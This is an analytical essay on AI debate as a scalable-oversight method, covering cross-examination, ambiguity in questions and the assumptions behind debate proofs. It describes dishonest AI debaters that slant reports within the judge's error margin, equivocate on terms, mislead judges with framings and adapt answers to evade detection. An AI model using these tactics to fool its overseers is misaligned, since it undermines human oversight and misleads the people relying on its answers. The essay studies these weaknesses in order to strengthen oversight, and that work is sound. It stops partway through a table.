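A debater whose meaning is clear can still choose what to emphasize. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a form of cross-examination in which one debater reports a series of probabilities and the other can ask the judge to check one of them. The judge can only estimate the correct figure, so the check has to allow a small error. A debater can use this margin to slant every report slightly and still win. The slanted reports can reveal information about a question the judge was never asked to decide, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of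 rounds. Holland and colleagues propose comparing reports across several rounds, which can catch a persistent slant that is too small to detect in a single round.

### Human substitutes for saved copies

The debaters at OpenAI were people and couldn't be copied, so the team needed a substitute. One solution was backtracking. The debaters told each other as much as they could about what they meant. If one gave an unexpected answer under cross-examination, both went back to the round in question. That debater confirmed the answer, and they replayed the debate from there, with the questioner free to choose different objections.

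If a debate ends without backtracking, each side has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, just as if both had committed to their meanings at the start. But backtracking could take exponentially long, and a debater who was about to lose could keep sending the debate back. Barnes and colleagues relied on good faith to prevent this. They considered that acceptable because AI debaters would not need backtracking.

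They also proposed a version with teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Alice and Bob can both write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If Alice suspects that Bob has adapted an answer to suit the current dispute, she can challenge it. Bob's partner then reads the debate and the notes up to the challenged answer, and answers the same question. Alice's partner sees the whole debate and both answers, and tries to guess which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins.

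The researchers had not tested this version when they published it, and readers soon found problems. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose has good reason to challenge even if Bob has done nothing wrong. A challenge also lets Alice's partner read the rest of the debate, which Bob's partner doesn't see. If the rules allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team might use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

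One reader suggested asking Bob and his partner the same yes-or-no question, with Alice winning if their answers differed. Another noted that the pair could agree to always say yes. Randomly reversing the question's wording for one of them might prevent this, but yes-or-no questions can still miss some cheating. In a word-guessing game, for example, a player can secretly switch to another word that fits the answers so far. Asking the partner whether there is a word would not reveal the switch, but asking what the word is could.

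Under the revised rules that Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020, Bob's partner answers the cross-examination questions in Bob's place, after reading the debate up to the relevant statement. This gives Bob a good reason to leave clear notes.

### Should a contradiction lose the debate?

The OpenAI rules told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A debater should lose if there was compelling evidence that they had lied or misled. If both debaters agreed on a claim, the judge could accept it. Barnes and colleagues argued that catching a lie can be much easier than weighing two whole arguments about a subject the judge doesn't understand.

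In practice, both debaters might be dishonest. Barnes and colleagues reply that the assumption that one debater is honest doesn't have to be true. They argue that if an honest debater would beat any dishonest one more than half the time under this rule, honesty is the best strategy, and it doesn't matter how the judge decides between two liars. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), however, lists the need for one truthful debater, proper incentives and equal ability among the assumptions that may be unrealistic, and looks for a proof method that needs only one AI system.

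Alternatively, the judge could choose the answer that seems more likely to be correct. A contradiction shows that a debater is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the other debater's answer is right, because the mistake may have nothing to do with the main question. Early in training, when both sides argue badly, catching one of them in a lie may give the judge very little evidence about which answer is better.

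But a judge who follows this approach may not teach the debaters much. An honest debater who exposes a contradiction gets no reward for it if the judge still finds the other answer more likely.

Punishing falsehoods can encourage debaters to say as little as possible. In the example with the list of numbers, Alice could state a false total and refuse to give the totals for the two halves, leaving Bob nothing to attack. Cross-examination makes this harder, since Bob can ask a copy of Alice for those totals and show the judge any refusal.

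Barnes and colleagues also worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty would give a model no credit for lying less, which could make honest strategies hard to learn. A reader replied that the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first, so lying less should still help. This reply holds only if judges also punish lies about minor points, and a debater caught lying will probably argue that the point was irrelevant.

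A reasonable compromise would be to treat a contradiction as decisive when the argument depends on it. The argument that the water spills over works only if "displacement" means one thing in one step and something else in the next, so a debater who gives both meanings has shown that the argument fails. Disagreement between copies about water in the cracks of the ice would not show that the argument fails. The judge might not be able to tell whether the argument depends on a given contradiction, but the debaters could debate this in the next round.

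### Tests with language models

Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they give no success rates. In 2025 and 2026, no one appears to have published a test in which language models debate and question saved copies of each other.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges could question two GPT-4o debaters between their turns. A judge could ask what a debater meant, but the debater had seen the whole exchange and could choose a convenient answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the AI debaters argued for three rounds and were instructed never to concede or abandon their assigned statement.

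Other researchers use "cross-examination" differently. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), it is a stage in which models choose from a list of attacks, such as objecting that a definition is too broad or too narrow. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a method in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single error for the judge to check. That paper's results are mathematical, and it lists testing with real language models as an open problem.

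The recent method most similar to the saved copy may be the one in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), a theoretical work in which the verifier can return a prover to an earlier point in their exchange. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes all current debate protocols, including cross-examination, as insufficient in some way. It asks whether researchers could add cross-examination to newer protocols without losing their protection against obfuscated arguments.

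In a fairly simple first experiment, researchers could ask a model what it meant by a claim, once with the full debate in view and once with everything after the claim removed, and compare the answers. Some of the models Choi and colleagues tested changed their reading of a tax rule when the payoffs changed, so there is reason to expect that some debaters would also change their answers once they knew which claim was under attack.

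## Who decides what the question means

Cross-examination can show what a debater meant, but neither debater wrote the question. If Alice and Bob disagree about what the traveller meant by "Where should I go on vacation?", questioning a saved copy of Bob can only show how Bob understood it.

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem when choosing physics puzzles for their debates. They wanted each puzzle to have one clearly right answer for anyone who understood it. Several puzzles seemed to meet this standard until the team built arguments for the dishonest side and found a reasonable case for a different answer. Such puzzles are a poor test of whether honesty wins, because the supposedly dishonest debater may be correctly answering the question as they read it.

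### A person who explains the wording

The team hoped to fix these puzzles by rewriting them, but later thought that even a long explanation might leave some ambiguity. Their revised 2020 rules therefore let debaters consult a question-definer, a person who makes the final decision on what the puzzle means.

The definer sees the debaters' questions about the wording, but not the debate. The definer can read other puzzles from the same set to learn which simplifications are normal, but cannot see the answer to the puzzle under debate. The definer should know roughly as much physics as the judge.

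The puzzle about the melting ice cube shows why this might help. Suppose the puzzle leaves out whether the water is fresh or salty. The level stays the same in fresh water but rises slightly in salt water, because salt water is denser, so the floating ice displaces a smaller volume than its meltwater fills. A debater who has to defend "the level rises" would therefore want the water to be salty.

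A definer who has read the other puzzles will probably say "fresh" without knowing which side this helps. It also matters that the definer doesn't know the answer, because someone who did might choose whichever reading makes it correct. And a definer who knows about as much physics as the judge is less likely to draw distinctions the judge wouldn't recognise.

But the debaters still choose what to ask. The debater defending "the level rises" could ask whether to treat the water as real water, with all its properties. A definer who can't see the debate may think this harmless and say yes, without realising that it allows arguments about dissolved salt. The opponent can ask a more direct question, but only after noticing the trick.

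The definer is also an expert on a certain kind of puzzle, but knows nothing about any particular person's needs. This is fine for physics puzzles, where the OpenAI team regarded arguments over wording mostly as a side effect of the experiment. It works less well for the traveller, because a stranger can't work out the traveller's budget and dates from the sentence.

### Choosing the better answer

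The same team changed what the judge decides. Their example was the sentence "The King of France is bald." France has no king, and philosophers disagree about whether this makes the sentence false or neither true nor false. A judge who has to rule on its truth must first take a side in that disagreement.

The team asked the judge which of two answers is better. The 2019 rules already required the judge to decide whether a claim with an objection was "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. Under the revised rules, debaters answer a series of smaller questions and can offer alternatives to each other's answers.

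Suppose someone asks whether the King of France is bald. Alice says "No", and Bob says "France has no king." Bob's answer is better on either philosophical view, so the judge doesn't have to decide which view is right. More generally, a judge who compares answers doesn't have to resolve an ambiguity if the same answer is better on every reasonable reading.

Asking the judge which answer is better doesn't remove the ambiguity if the ranking depends on how the question is read. If the question is whether the king of France is bald, someone reading a history of the 1780s would be better served by a description of Louis XVI's hair than by "France has no king". The judge can't compare the two answers without knowing which century the question is about.

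A debater could also cover both readings by saying that there is no king today and then describing Louis XVI. This would beat either answer alone, as long as it fits within the word limit. But debaters can do this only if they are allowed to write their own answers.

Some questions have no right answer on any precise reading. A reader of the team's first write-up gave the example "Are viruses alive?", which is hard to answer because "alive" is vaguely defined. People have dealt with this question by explaining the complications instead of answering yes or no. A judge looking for the better answer could reward a debater for doing the same.

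The same reader doubted that this would work for questions of value. Someone who asks whether it is right to do A or B still has to do one of them, even after deciding that "right" is too vague. The judge could declare a tie, but a method that often ends in ties wouldn't help people much with their decisions.

### Finding out what the judge wants

An experimenter can avoid the problem by using an answer key. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) held debates about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The judge had to choose the answer the question's writer had marked as correct. If a question was flawed, the debaters could argue about what the writer meant and what mistakes the writer might have made.

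In one of these debates, the question asked for the specialties of two doctors, one in a red uniform and one in green. The possible answers were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". Both were wrong, because the story says the uniforms stand for medicine and surgery.

The debater defending "Blood, Brain" admitted this at once and quoted the passage, then argued that the writer probably associated the red doctor with blood because that doctor runs blood tests and looks for a vein. The opponent claimed that the doctors had no specialties and shared the work. The judge gave "Unknown", the marked answer, a probability of 60%, so the verdict counted as correct even though the losing debater had described the story more accurately.

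Michael and colleagues picked this transcript as an illustration, so it is not typical, but their debaters rated about one in ten of the marked answers as completely arguable.

A real user has no answer key to settle what an unclear question means. Michael and colleagues point out that the meaning then depends on the judge's situation, including why they are asking and what they value. The debaters might already have this information from a user profile, infer it from what the judge says, or ask for it. The protocol might have to let them ask before they commit to an answer.

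Debaters who ask their questions before taking sides don't know which replies will help them. Once a debater is defending Bali, it has good reason to ask whether the traveller likes warm weather, but none to ask about the passport.

Language models rarely ask for clarification unless told to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of them could recognise ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. But when they were just given such questions to answer, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. A debate protocol should therefore probably require debaters to list the possible readings. This would cause some false alarms, since the same models often called clear questions ambiguous.

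Telling a model to ask about ambiguity can lead to longer conversations and unnecessary questions. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models talk to a simulated user with a fixed set of preferences. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation without special instructions. When told to ask about any ambiguity it noticed, it made 0.28, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. It also asked almost two questions per conversation about points it had already raised or the user had already settled.

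Debaters would have to be more selective about what they ask, because a judge with ten minutes can't answer questions from both sides about every detail. Under OpenAI's rules for its own models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, the assistant should consider how harmful a wrong assumption would be, for example if a text meant for the user's spouse might go to an ex. By the same test, the most important questions in a debate would be those whose replies could change which answer wins.

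Debaters could also state their reading and carry on. Wen, Dong and colleagues removed details from research questions in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) and gave the questions to three AI research agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. The agents usually didn't notice that anything was missing. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption instead of asking the user.

The researchers tested four conditions, leaving out a question's scope, its exact terms, the user's preferences, or all three. In three of these conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed the gap. Stating the assumption may not have caused the greater loss, since agents may have noticed only the more serious gaps, but the result does show that an openly stated assumption can still be wrong. The agents' citations also supported their claims about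 as well as before, so a judge who only checked the evidence could easily approve a well-supported answer to the wrong question.

In a debate, the opponent can at least attack a stated assumption. But the debaters may also try to change what the judge wants. Michael and colleagues warn that a malicious debater could persuade the judge to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's interests. For example, Bob might convince the traveller that a vacation needs a beach, and win the debate before anyone mentions the passport.

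Barnes and colleagues saw something similar in their physics debates. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater seemed to do worse if it spent the debate attacking this argument instead of presenting its own. So the team had both sides present their arguments at the same time. Debaters could also propose their readings of the question at the same time, so that the judge would see both before accepting either.

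### Asking the author's snapshot

A question could instead mean whatever its author would have said it meant at the time of writing. In the comments on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues, a team member says they define questions this way. They imagine taking a snapshot of the author at that moment and asking it what the question meant. For questions that AI debaters write during a debate, this works much like cross-examination, because the system can save a copy of the debater. For a human author, someone has to ask before the debate starts or guess what the snapshot would say.

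The snapshot knows only what the author knew. The researcher imagined asking it whether a question is equivalent to "should I eat potatoes tonight?" If the answer depends on what the author ought to eat, the snapshot can't tell. But it could answer a conditional version, such as whether the two questions would be equivalent if a particular debater thought the author should eat potatoes. The researcher thought this would work as long as the condition referred only to one debater's beliefs.

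The researcher was fairly comfortable using snapshots for the debaters' own questions, but less sure about using them for the main question of the debate. The researcher thought there is really only one such question, "what should I do?", and that its meaning depends on how the person asking would clarify it. The researcher didn't know whether that meaning should include things the person doesn't know yet.

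If the judge reads the question as the asker currently understands it, a debater could win with advice that relies on the asker's mistake. The alternative is to read it as the asker would have meant it after learning more, but someone has to work out that meaning, and it could depend on who informs the asker and what the asker hears first.

When people rewrite a question after seeing an answer, they often add information. Wen and colleagues collected 203 queries that three junior researchers had rewritten after an AI research agent answered them. In 176 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first, most often about the question's scope. The study included only rewritten queries, so it doesn't show how common such additions are overall. It also doesn't show which details the researchers had in mind from the start, and a snapshot could have supplied only those details.

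### The vacation question under each rule

Suppose the traveller has a week free next month and prefers warm places. Their passport has expired, though they believe it is still valid, and a new one will take two months. They can visit Alaska without a passport, but not Bali. Alice and Bob know all this and disagree only about what "Where should I go on vacation?" means.

| Rule | What decides the meaning | Likely winner |
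|---|---|---|
| Question-definer | A stranger sees no date in the question and tells the debaters to assume that both trips are possible | Bali |
| Better answer, with one place per debater | The judge has to weigh warm weather against being able to travel next month | Unclear |
| Better answer, in the debaters' own words | A debater can suggest Alaska next month and Bali after the passport arrives | The combined answer |
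| Judge's situation | The traveller says that the dates are fixed | Alaska |
| Author's snapshot | The snapshot thinks the passport is valid and says that any country will do | Bali |

The traveller can't use the advice to go to Bali next month, so the definer and the snapshot both work poorly here. The definer would do better with a physics puzzle, where the answer doesn't depend on anyone's plans.

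Two of these results could change if a debater asked a different question. Bob could ask the traveller whether they would wait a few months for much better beaches. The traveller might agree, and Bali would win. Bob's question could be manipulation or good advice the traveller hadn't considered. Alice could ask the snapshot whether Bali would still count if the passport turned out to have expired. The snapshot would probably say no, and Alaska would win.

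With the combined answer, no one has to decide which trip the traveller meant. Under the 2018 rules, both debaters could give that answer and would have little left to argue about. If an experimenter instead assigns Alaska to one debater and Bali to the other, neither can give the combined answer, and they may argue over wording when they could otherwise have avoided it.

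## Where proofs about debate assume a shared reading

To prove that honesty wins a debate, researchers first have to define the right answer. They usually do this by modelling human judgement as an oracle that takes a small question and returns an answer. The oracle's answer depends on the words of the question, not on what the debater who wrote them meant. We therefore learn little about ambiguity from the theorems, but their assumptions about the oracle determine which differences in reading the proofs allow.

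### One oracle for the judge and both debaters

In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider tasks such as drafting a contract, where people must judge what the text means and a misplaced comma can cost millions. The honest debater does little more work than it would need to solve the problem alone, and under suitable conditions the judge answers a fixed number of questions regardless of the argument's length.

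Alice carries out a plan written in ordinary language. In one example, she reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and one step is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. People disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so the oracle picks a person at random and returns that person's answer. The probability of a "yes" is the share of people who would say yes.

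The judge and both debaters use the same oracle. The judge consults it by asking real people. The debaters are models that have learned to predict what people would say. The proof assumes that they can predict this very accurately, although they may lie about their predictions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may credit the models with too much ability.

The debate then runs as follows:

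1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is yes, given the earlier results that matter for this step.
2. The debaters turn this probability into a yes or a no by drawing a random number. Both contribute to the draw, so neither can control it.
3. Bob can accept the step, or stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability.
4. If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure. Otherwise, Bob wins.
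5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

Suppose Alice says 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a study, and Bob disputes this. If only 40% of the people sampled find one, Bob wins.

The theorem applies when the plan would end in "yes" more than two thirds or less than one third of the time. In the first case, Alice wins at least 60% of debates if she is honest, whatever Bob does. In the second, Alice wins at most 40% if Bob is honest. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable.

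The judge compares Alice's figure with people's actual answers. If a quarter of them interpret "flaw" unusually broadly, their answers count too. So the debaters have to know how the judges as a group will answer, but they don't have to share any particular judge's reading of the question.

### When some judges read a claim differently

Small errors can add up over a long plan, so the theorem also requires the plan to be K-Lipschitz. This limits how much the final result can change when the answers to individual questions change:

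|P(M ends in yes with O) − P(M ends in yes with O′)| < K × the largest difference between O and O′ on any question

Here M is the plan, and O and O′ are two oracles. If the probability of a "yes" differs between O and O′ by at most δ on every question, the probability that the plan ends in "yes" differs by at most Kδ.

A plan that averages many people's answers meets this condition with a small K, because a few changed answers barely move the average. A small K is not enough for a plan whose result depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd, since one changed answer reverses it.

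Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced the condition to handle small errors in estimating what people would say. They don't apply it to ambiguity, so the following example is an inference from their definition. Let O be a group of judges who all read the questions as intended, and let O′ be the same group after a fraction δ of them have adopted another reading. The other judges answer as before, so the probability of a given answer to any question changes by at most δ.

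Suppose the plan contains two questions about a caffeine study: "Is it free of clear flaws?" and "Does it show that caffeine improves learning?" Its final answer is "yes" only if both answers are yes. Each question can change the final probability by at most δ, so K = 2.

Suppose that under the intended reading, the plan ends in "yes" with probability 2/3. Some judges take "learning" to mean exam results, while others take it to mean what students still remember a year later. The final probability of "yes" is at least 2/3 − 2δ, so it can drop below 1/2 only if δ is more than 1/12. If 8 in 100 judges use the other reading, the probability is at least 50.7%, but if 9 in 100 do, it could be as low as 48.7%.

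This is a cautious bound. If both questions start with the same share of yes answers, about 82%, each would have to lose about 11 percentage points before the result fell below 1/2. But the theorem stops applying earlier, because it covers "yes" results only above 2/3.

The check in step 4 would also be impractical with the constants in the published proof, so a real debate would need a much looser check. For K = 2, Alice's figure would have to be within a tenth of a percentage point of the survey result, and the judge would need about 80 million answers.

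### When the meaning changes between steps

The calculation above assumes a stable split among the judges, so that each question keeps the same probability of a "yes" throughout the debate. Equivocation is different because the same word appears in two questions, and the same judge may read it differently in each.

In the iceberg debate, suppose 90% of judges agree that "the iceberg's displacement increases", because they think of the ice alone. Suppose 90% also agree that "if the iceberg's displacement increases, the water spills over", because they think of the ice and the trapped air together. A plan that accepts the conclusion when both answers are yes will accept it 81% of the time.

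Bob knows the conclusion is false, but he has nothing to dispute, because Alice's two figures are accurate and a survey would confirm them. This plan would reach the wrong answer with these judges. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only the answer that the plan would reach with them, whether or not that answer is correct.

The plan could include a third question, whether "displacement" means the same thing in both steps, but someone would have to think of adding it. In another version of the protocol, Alice writes the plan herself and has to justify it step by step, which gives people a chance to notice the problem. Doubly-efficient debate also uses cross-examination, but in the protocol above the debaters question copies of each other only to get random numbers, not to ask what a word means.

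### Arguments that can survive a few errors

Doubly-efficient debate requires the debaters to work through the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this in prover-estimator debate. Alice recursively breaks a claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates their probabilities. A fixed rule turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the main claim. The oracle now gives a single yes or no to each question, so the model cannot represent judges who disagree.

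An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. Suppose each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of getting the wrong answer. The argument is ρ-stable if the main claim then gets the wrong answer with probability at most ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together.

For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug is effective, and the main claim is that most studies do. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies. If each favourable study has a one in four chance of being wrong, the errors could in the worst case always overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In an argument with 99 steps that all have to be true, ρ is 99, because a single error makes the argument fail.

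The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that led to an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. Bob can defeat false arguments on average even if they are unstable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it accept more false claims.

The later protocol by Li and colleagues has the same requirement, which they call fractional block sensitivity. If Alice's main claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of still following an error each time the debate moves down a level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her in each debate, so about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If Alice splits every claim into 99 parts at each of those levels, checking every part would take 970,299 questions to the judge. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better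 if the judge only answers individual questions.

Only Alice needs to predict the judge in this protocol. Bob uses the rule to work out how often to pick each sub-claim, then picks one at random. Alice loses if her answer to the last question doesn't match the judge's, which can happen when she is honest but reads the question differently.

Neither paper discusses what stability means for ambiguous claims, but the drug example suggests that it helps much less when the same misreading affects every sub-claim than when misreadings are scattered. If another reading of "effective" changes the result for fewer than a quarter of the favourable studies, the majority stands. But the word appears in every sub-claim, so if Alice means that the drug relieves symptoms and the judge thinks she means that it cures the disease, the judge might reject most of the studies.

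It doesn't prevent equivocation either. The iceberg argument has two premises, so its ρ is 2, which would be within a limit of 4. If the judge accepts each premise when seeing it alone, Alice wins whichever one Bob picks.

The proof excludes this case through a different assumption, that the rule gives the right answer to the main claim whenever the sub-claims have the right answers. The iceberg argument fails this test, since the judge answers yes to both premises and the conclusion is false. Li and colleagues require that people can easily check whether an argument passes the test, and they allow the rule to reject arguments that are hard to check. So someone who can still see both premises has to notice that "displacement" has changed its meaning.

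### Errors that judges share

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 that compares debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and has people judge every end point. Nobody could run this process in practice, but debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers.

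For those answers to be true, the sketch assumes "good human input", meaning that people reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they have to judge. Random mistakes should average out during training, so Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about systematic ones. They also expect a model to stand in for the human judges, and it must imitate them accurately.

They list changing definitions as one way the argument could fail. If a term means different things in different sub-claims and people judge only the end points, even the imaginary process might not catch the change, so a more thorough debate of the same kind wouldn't help. They write that cross-examination avoids this problem but prover-estimator debate does not, and they hope future protocols can combine the two.

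Prover-estimator debate shares one feature with cross-examination. In the last round, Alice has to supply the evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adapt it to the dispute. But two sub-claims can still use the same term in different ways.

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges in subjects like mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, though they warn that the results might not carry over to other subjects. The results are especially unlikely to carry over to ambiguous claims, because mathematical terms have precise definitions, and judges who do very well on such a test could still disagree about what a word like "effective" means.

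*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers a weaker assumption, that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly but nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may replace the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such replacement.

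In the iceberg debate, an honest Bob could use this power to change the judge's answer about one of the premises. But a dishonest Bob could change correct answers, so an honest Alice can't rely on just a few questions. A commenter on Irving's post pointed out that the questions relevant to a debate may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, in which case Bob might be able to change every relevant answer.

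To keep Bob consistent, Irving suggests using a copy of him saved before the debate. The system resets this copy for each question, and the copy decides whether Bob may replace the answer.

Irving also points out that the fraction depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people misread 1 in 100 of the questions they normally encounter. Trained debaters might steer every debate towards those questions, and the judge would then misread almost every question. Ambiguity makes this more likely, because a dishonest debater has good reason to look for phrases that people misread.

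Buhl and Irving later helped write a more pessimistic paper, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It argues that alignment research includes many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A post with the same title adds that debate may not work for such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence. A shared misreading could be one source of correlation. If twenty judges all misunderstand "effective" in the same way, their agreement is hardly better evidence than a single judge's opinion.

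### True statements and an ideal judge

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define truth without reference to the judge. In their main model, the world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on the features' values in a fixed way. The debaters see all the features, and each gives an answer and then reveals features in turn, up to N of them. They don't lie about features, because the judge could check one and punish a lie.

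The judge starts with the correct prior (the true probability of each way the world could be) and updates correctly on what each revealed feature shows, but doesn't consider why a debater chose to reveal that feature and not another. A debater does better the closer their answer is to the judge's final estimate, relative to their opponent's answer.

If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal everything relevant, so both do best by giving the true answer. The debate can fail if the answer depends on even one more feature.

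For example, suppose the traveller can go to Bali if the passport arrives in time and the flight has a free seat. Both are true, but the judge gives each a 50% chance at first. Each debater may reveal one fact. If one reveals that there is a free seat, the other can reveal the colour of the plane instead of mentioning the passport. The judge then gives the trip a 50% chance, so the best answer for both debaters is "50%", although the true answer is "yes".

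If each debater could reveal two facts, either debater could convince the judge of the true answer. But this works only if the judge understands the facts as the debater means them. Suppose a debater truthfully says that "expedited service takes two weeks", counting from posting the form to receiving the passport. A judge who thinks this covers only processing may still doubt that the passport will arrive in time. So even a judge who reasons perfectly can hear every relevant fact and still not reach the true answer.

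Such misunderstandings can't arise in the model because each statement gives the value of one feature, and everyone who hears it rules out the same possibilities. The model therefore assumes a shared interpretation as well as a correct prior.

Part of the proof doesn't need these assumptions. Kovařík and Carey work out the debaters' best answers from the beliefs the judge could end up with, depending on who argues first. The same reasoning should apply to a judge with a mistaken prior or an unusual reading, as long as both debaters know how that judge will react. But it no longer follows that the judge's final belief is true.

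They also suggest that if changing who speaks first greatly changes the debaters' scores, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well. This test wouldn't reveal a stable misreading, since the judge could reach the same mistaken belief in either order.

Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their model leaves out broader claims, such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", which they consider critical to the success of debate. Such claims are much more open to different readings than claims about the value of a single feature.

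### Learning how the judge reads

The proofs above assume that the debaters already know how the judge will respond, or can find out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its debaters know only a range of possible judges, and have to work out which one they face from the verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers.

In one example, the first debater chooses one of two answers and one of two arguments. The strong argument always leads the judge to the correct answer. With the weak one, the judge accepts whatever the opponent replies. If the opponent always disagrees, the first debater finds the correct answer after losing 1.5 times on average. If the opponent always agrees, the first debater has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and will then keep winning without learning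 the correct answer.

Mistakes by the judge make learning much harder. Suppose the debaters would make at most *d* mistakes with a reliable judge. Lechner and colleagues show that if the judge gives the wrong verdict in *k* rounds, the debaters' mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* times *d*. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to the rate of wrong feedback.

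Debaters may be unable to learn to predict a judge who reads claims inconsistently, for example by occasionally taking a familiar phrase in a new sense.

### Which proofs need identical readings

For the debaters, being able to predict the judge is generally enough, and some of them don't even need that. The proofs differ in what an honest debater has to know and in where a difference in reading would do damage:

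| Proof | What an honest debater has to know about the judge | Where readings have to match |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | How often people would say yes to each question | Between the steps of the plan |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice needs the judge's answers, while Bob needs only probabilities that Alice can't fault | Between the sub-claims and the main claim |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Alice needs the judge's answers, while Bob needs only the rule | Between the sub-claims and the main claim |
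| Kovařík and Carey's model | How the judge's belief changes with each fact | In the question and in every statement |
| Lechner and colleagues' model | Only the range of possible judges at first | Between one round and the next |

Only Kovařík and Carey's result requires the judge and both debaters to read everything the same way, because it compares the judge's belief with a truth that doesn't depend on the judge. The three debate protocols in the table define the right answer by the judge's own answers, so a debater can privately have a different reading, as long as the debater can predict the judge where the protocol requires it and words keep the same meaning throughout an argument.

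The same is true of the 2018 PSPACE result, where a fixed program replaces the judge. But when the judge's answers define what is right, the proofs can't show that the judge understood the question as the asker meant it.

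## Why the same statement can leave people with different beliefs

The proofs about debate take the judge's answers as given and don't describe how a judge gets from a sentence to a belief. Halpern and Kets (2014) use game theory to model this step in *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors*, published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2015. The people in their model speak the same language and start from the same probabilities, but don't always read a sentence the same way.

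Halpern and Kets argue against a view they trace to the game theorists John Harsanyi and Robert Aumann, that rational people end up with different beliefs only if they have received different information. They show that this view fails when the information is ambiguous. Two people can receive the same message, reason perfectly, and still disagree.

### One language, several readings

Halpern and Kets write their model as M = (Ω, μ, (Πᵢ), (πᵢ)), where *i* stands for any of the players:

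- Ω is a set of states. Each state describes everything relevant, and one of them is the actual state.
- μ is the common prior, the probability that everyone gives to each state before learning anything.
- πᵢ is player *i*'s interpretation. It gives "true" or "false" for every basic sentence in every state.
- Πᵢ is player *i*'s information. It groups together the states that player *i* can't tell apart.

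Player *i*'s reading of a sentence *p*, written ⟦p⟧ᵢ, is the set of states in which *i* counts *p* as true. If π₁ = π₂ = … = πₙ, all the players read every sentence the same way, and M is a common-interpretation structure. Standard models in economics have only one π, so they assume a common interpretation.

Players can also talk about each other's beliefs. "Player 2 is certain that *p*" always uses player 2's reading of *p*, whoever is speaking, so everyone agrees on what would make the sentence true, even if they disagree about *p* itself.

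Players learn about the actual state ω from signals. A signal σ is a sentence, which can stand for a message or for something a player observes, and recᵢ(σ) means "player *i* received σ". A player who receives σ rules out every state in which, on their own reading, they would not have received it. They then update the prior in the usual way. Their posterior for an event E is:

μ(E | Πᵢ(ω)) = μ(E ∩ Πᵢ(ω)) / μ(Πᵢ(ω)), where Πᵢ(ω) = ⟦recᵢ(σ)⟧ᵢ

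The same prior and the same σ can thus produce different posteriors, because the set Πᵢ(ω) depends on the player.

### The burgundy car

Halpern and Kets illustrate this with two people looking at a car in some shade of red. Both use the words "rosewood", "burgundy" and "scarlet", but they draw the boundaries in different places. Player 1 calls the car burgundy between 399 and 404 nanometres, and player 2 between 401 and 406. (The wavelengths are only for illustration, since real light at 400 nanometres is violet.)

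There are three states, which we can take to be equally likely:

| State | Wavelength | Player 1 sees | Player 2 sees | *q*: "between 399 and 404 nanometres" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁ | 400 | Burgundy | Rosewood | True |
| ω₂ | 403 | Burgundy | Burgundy | True |
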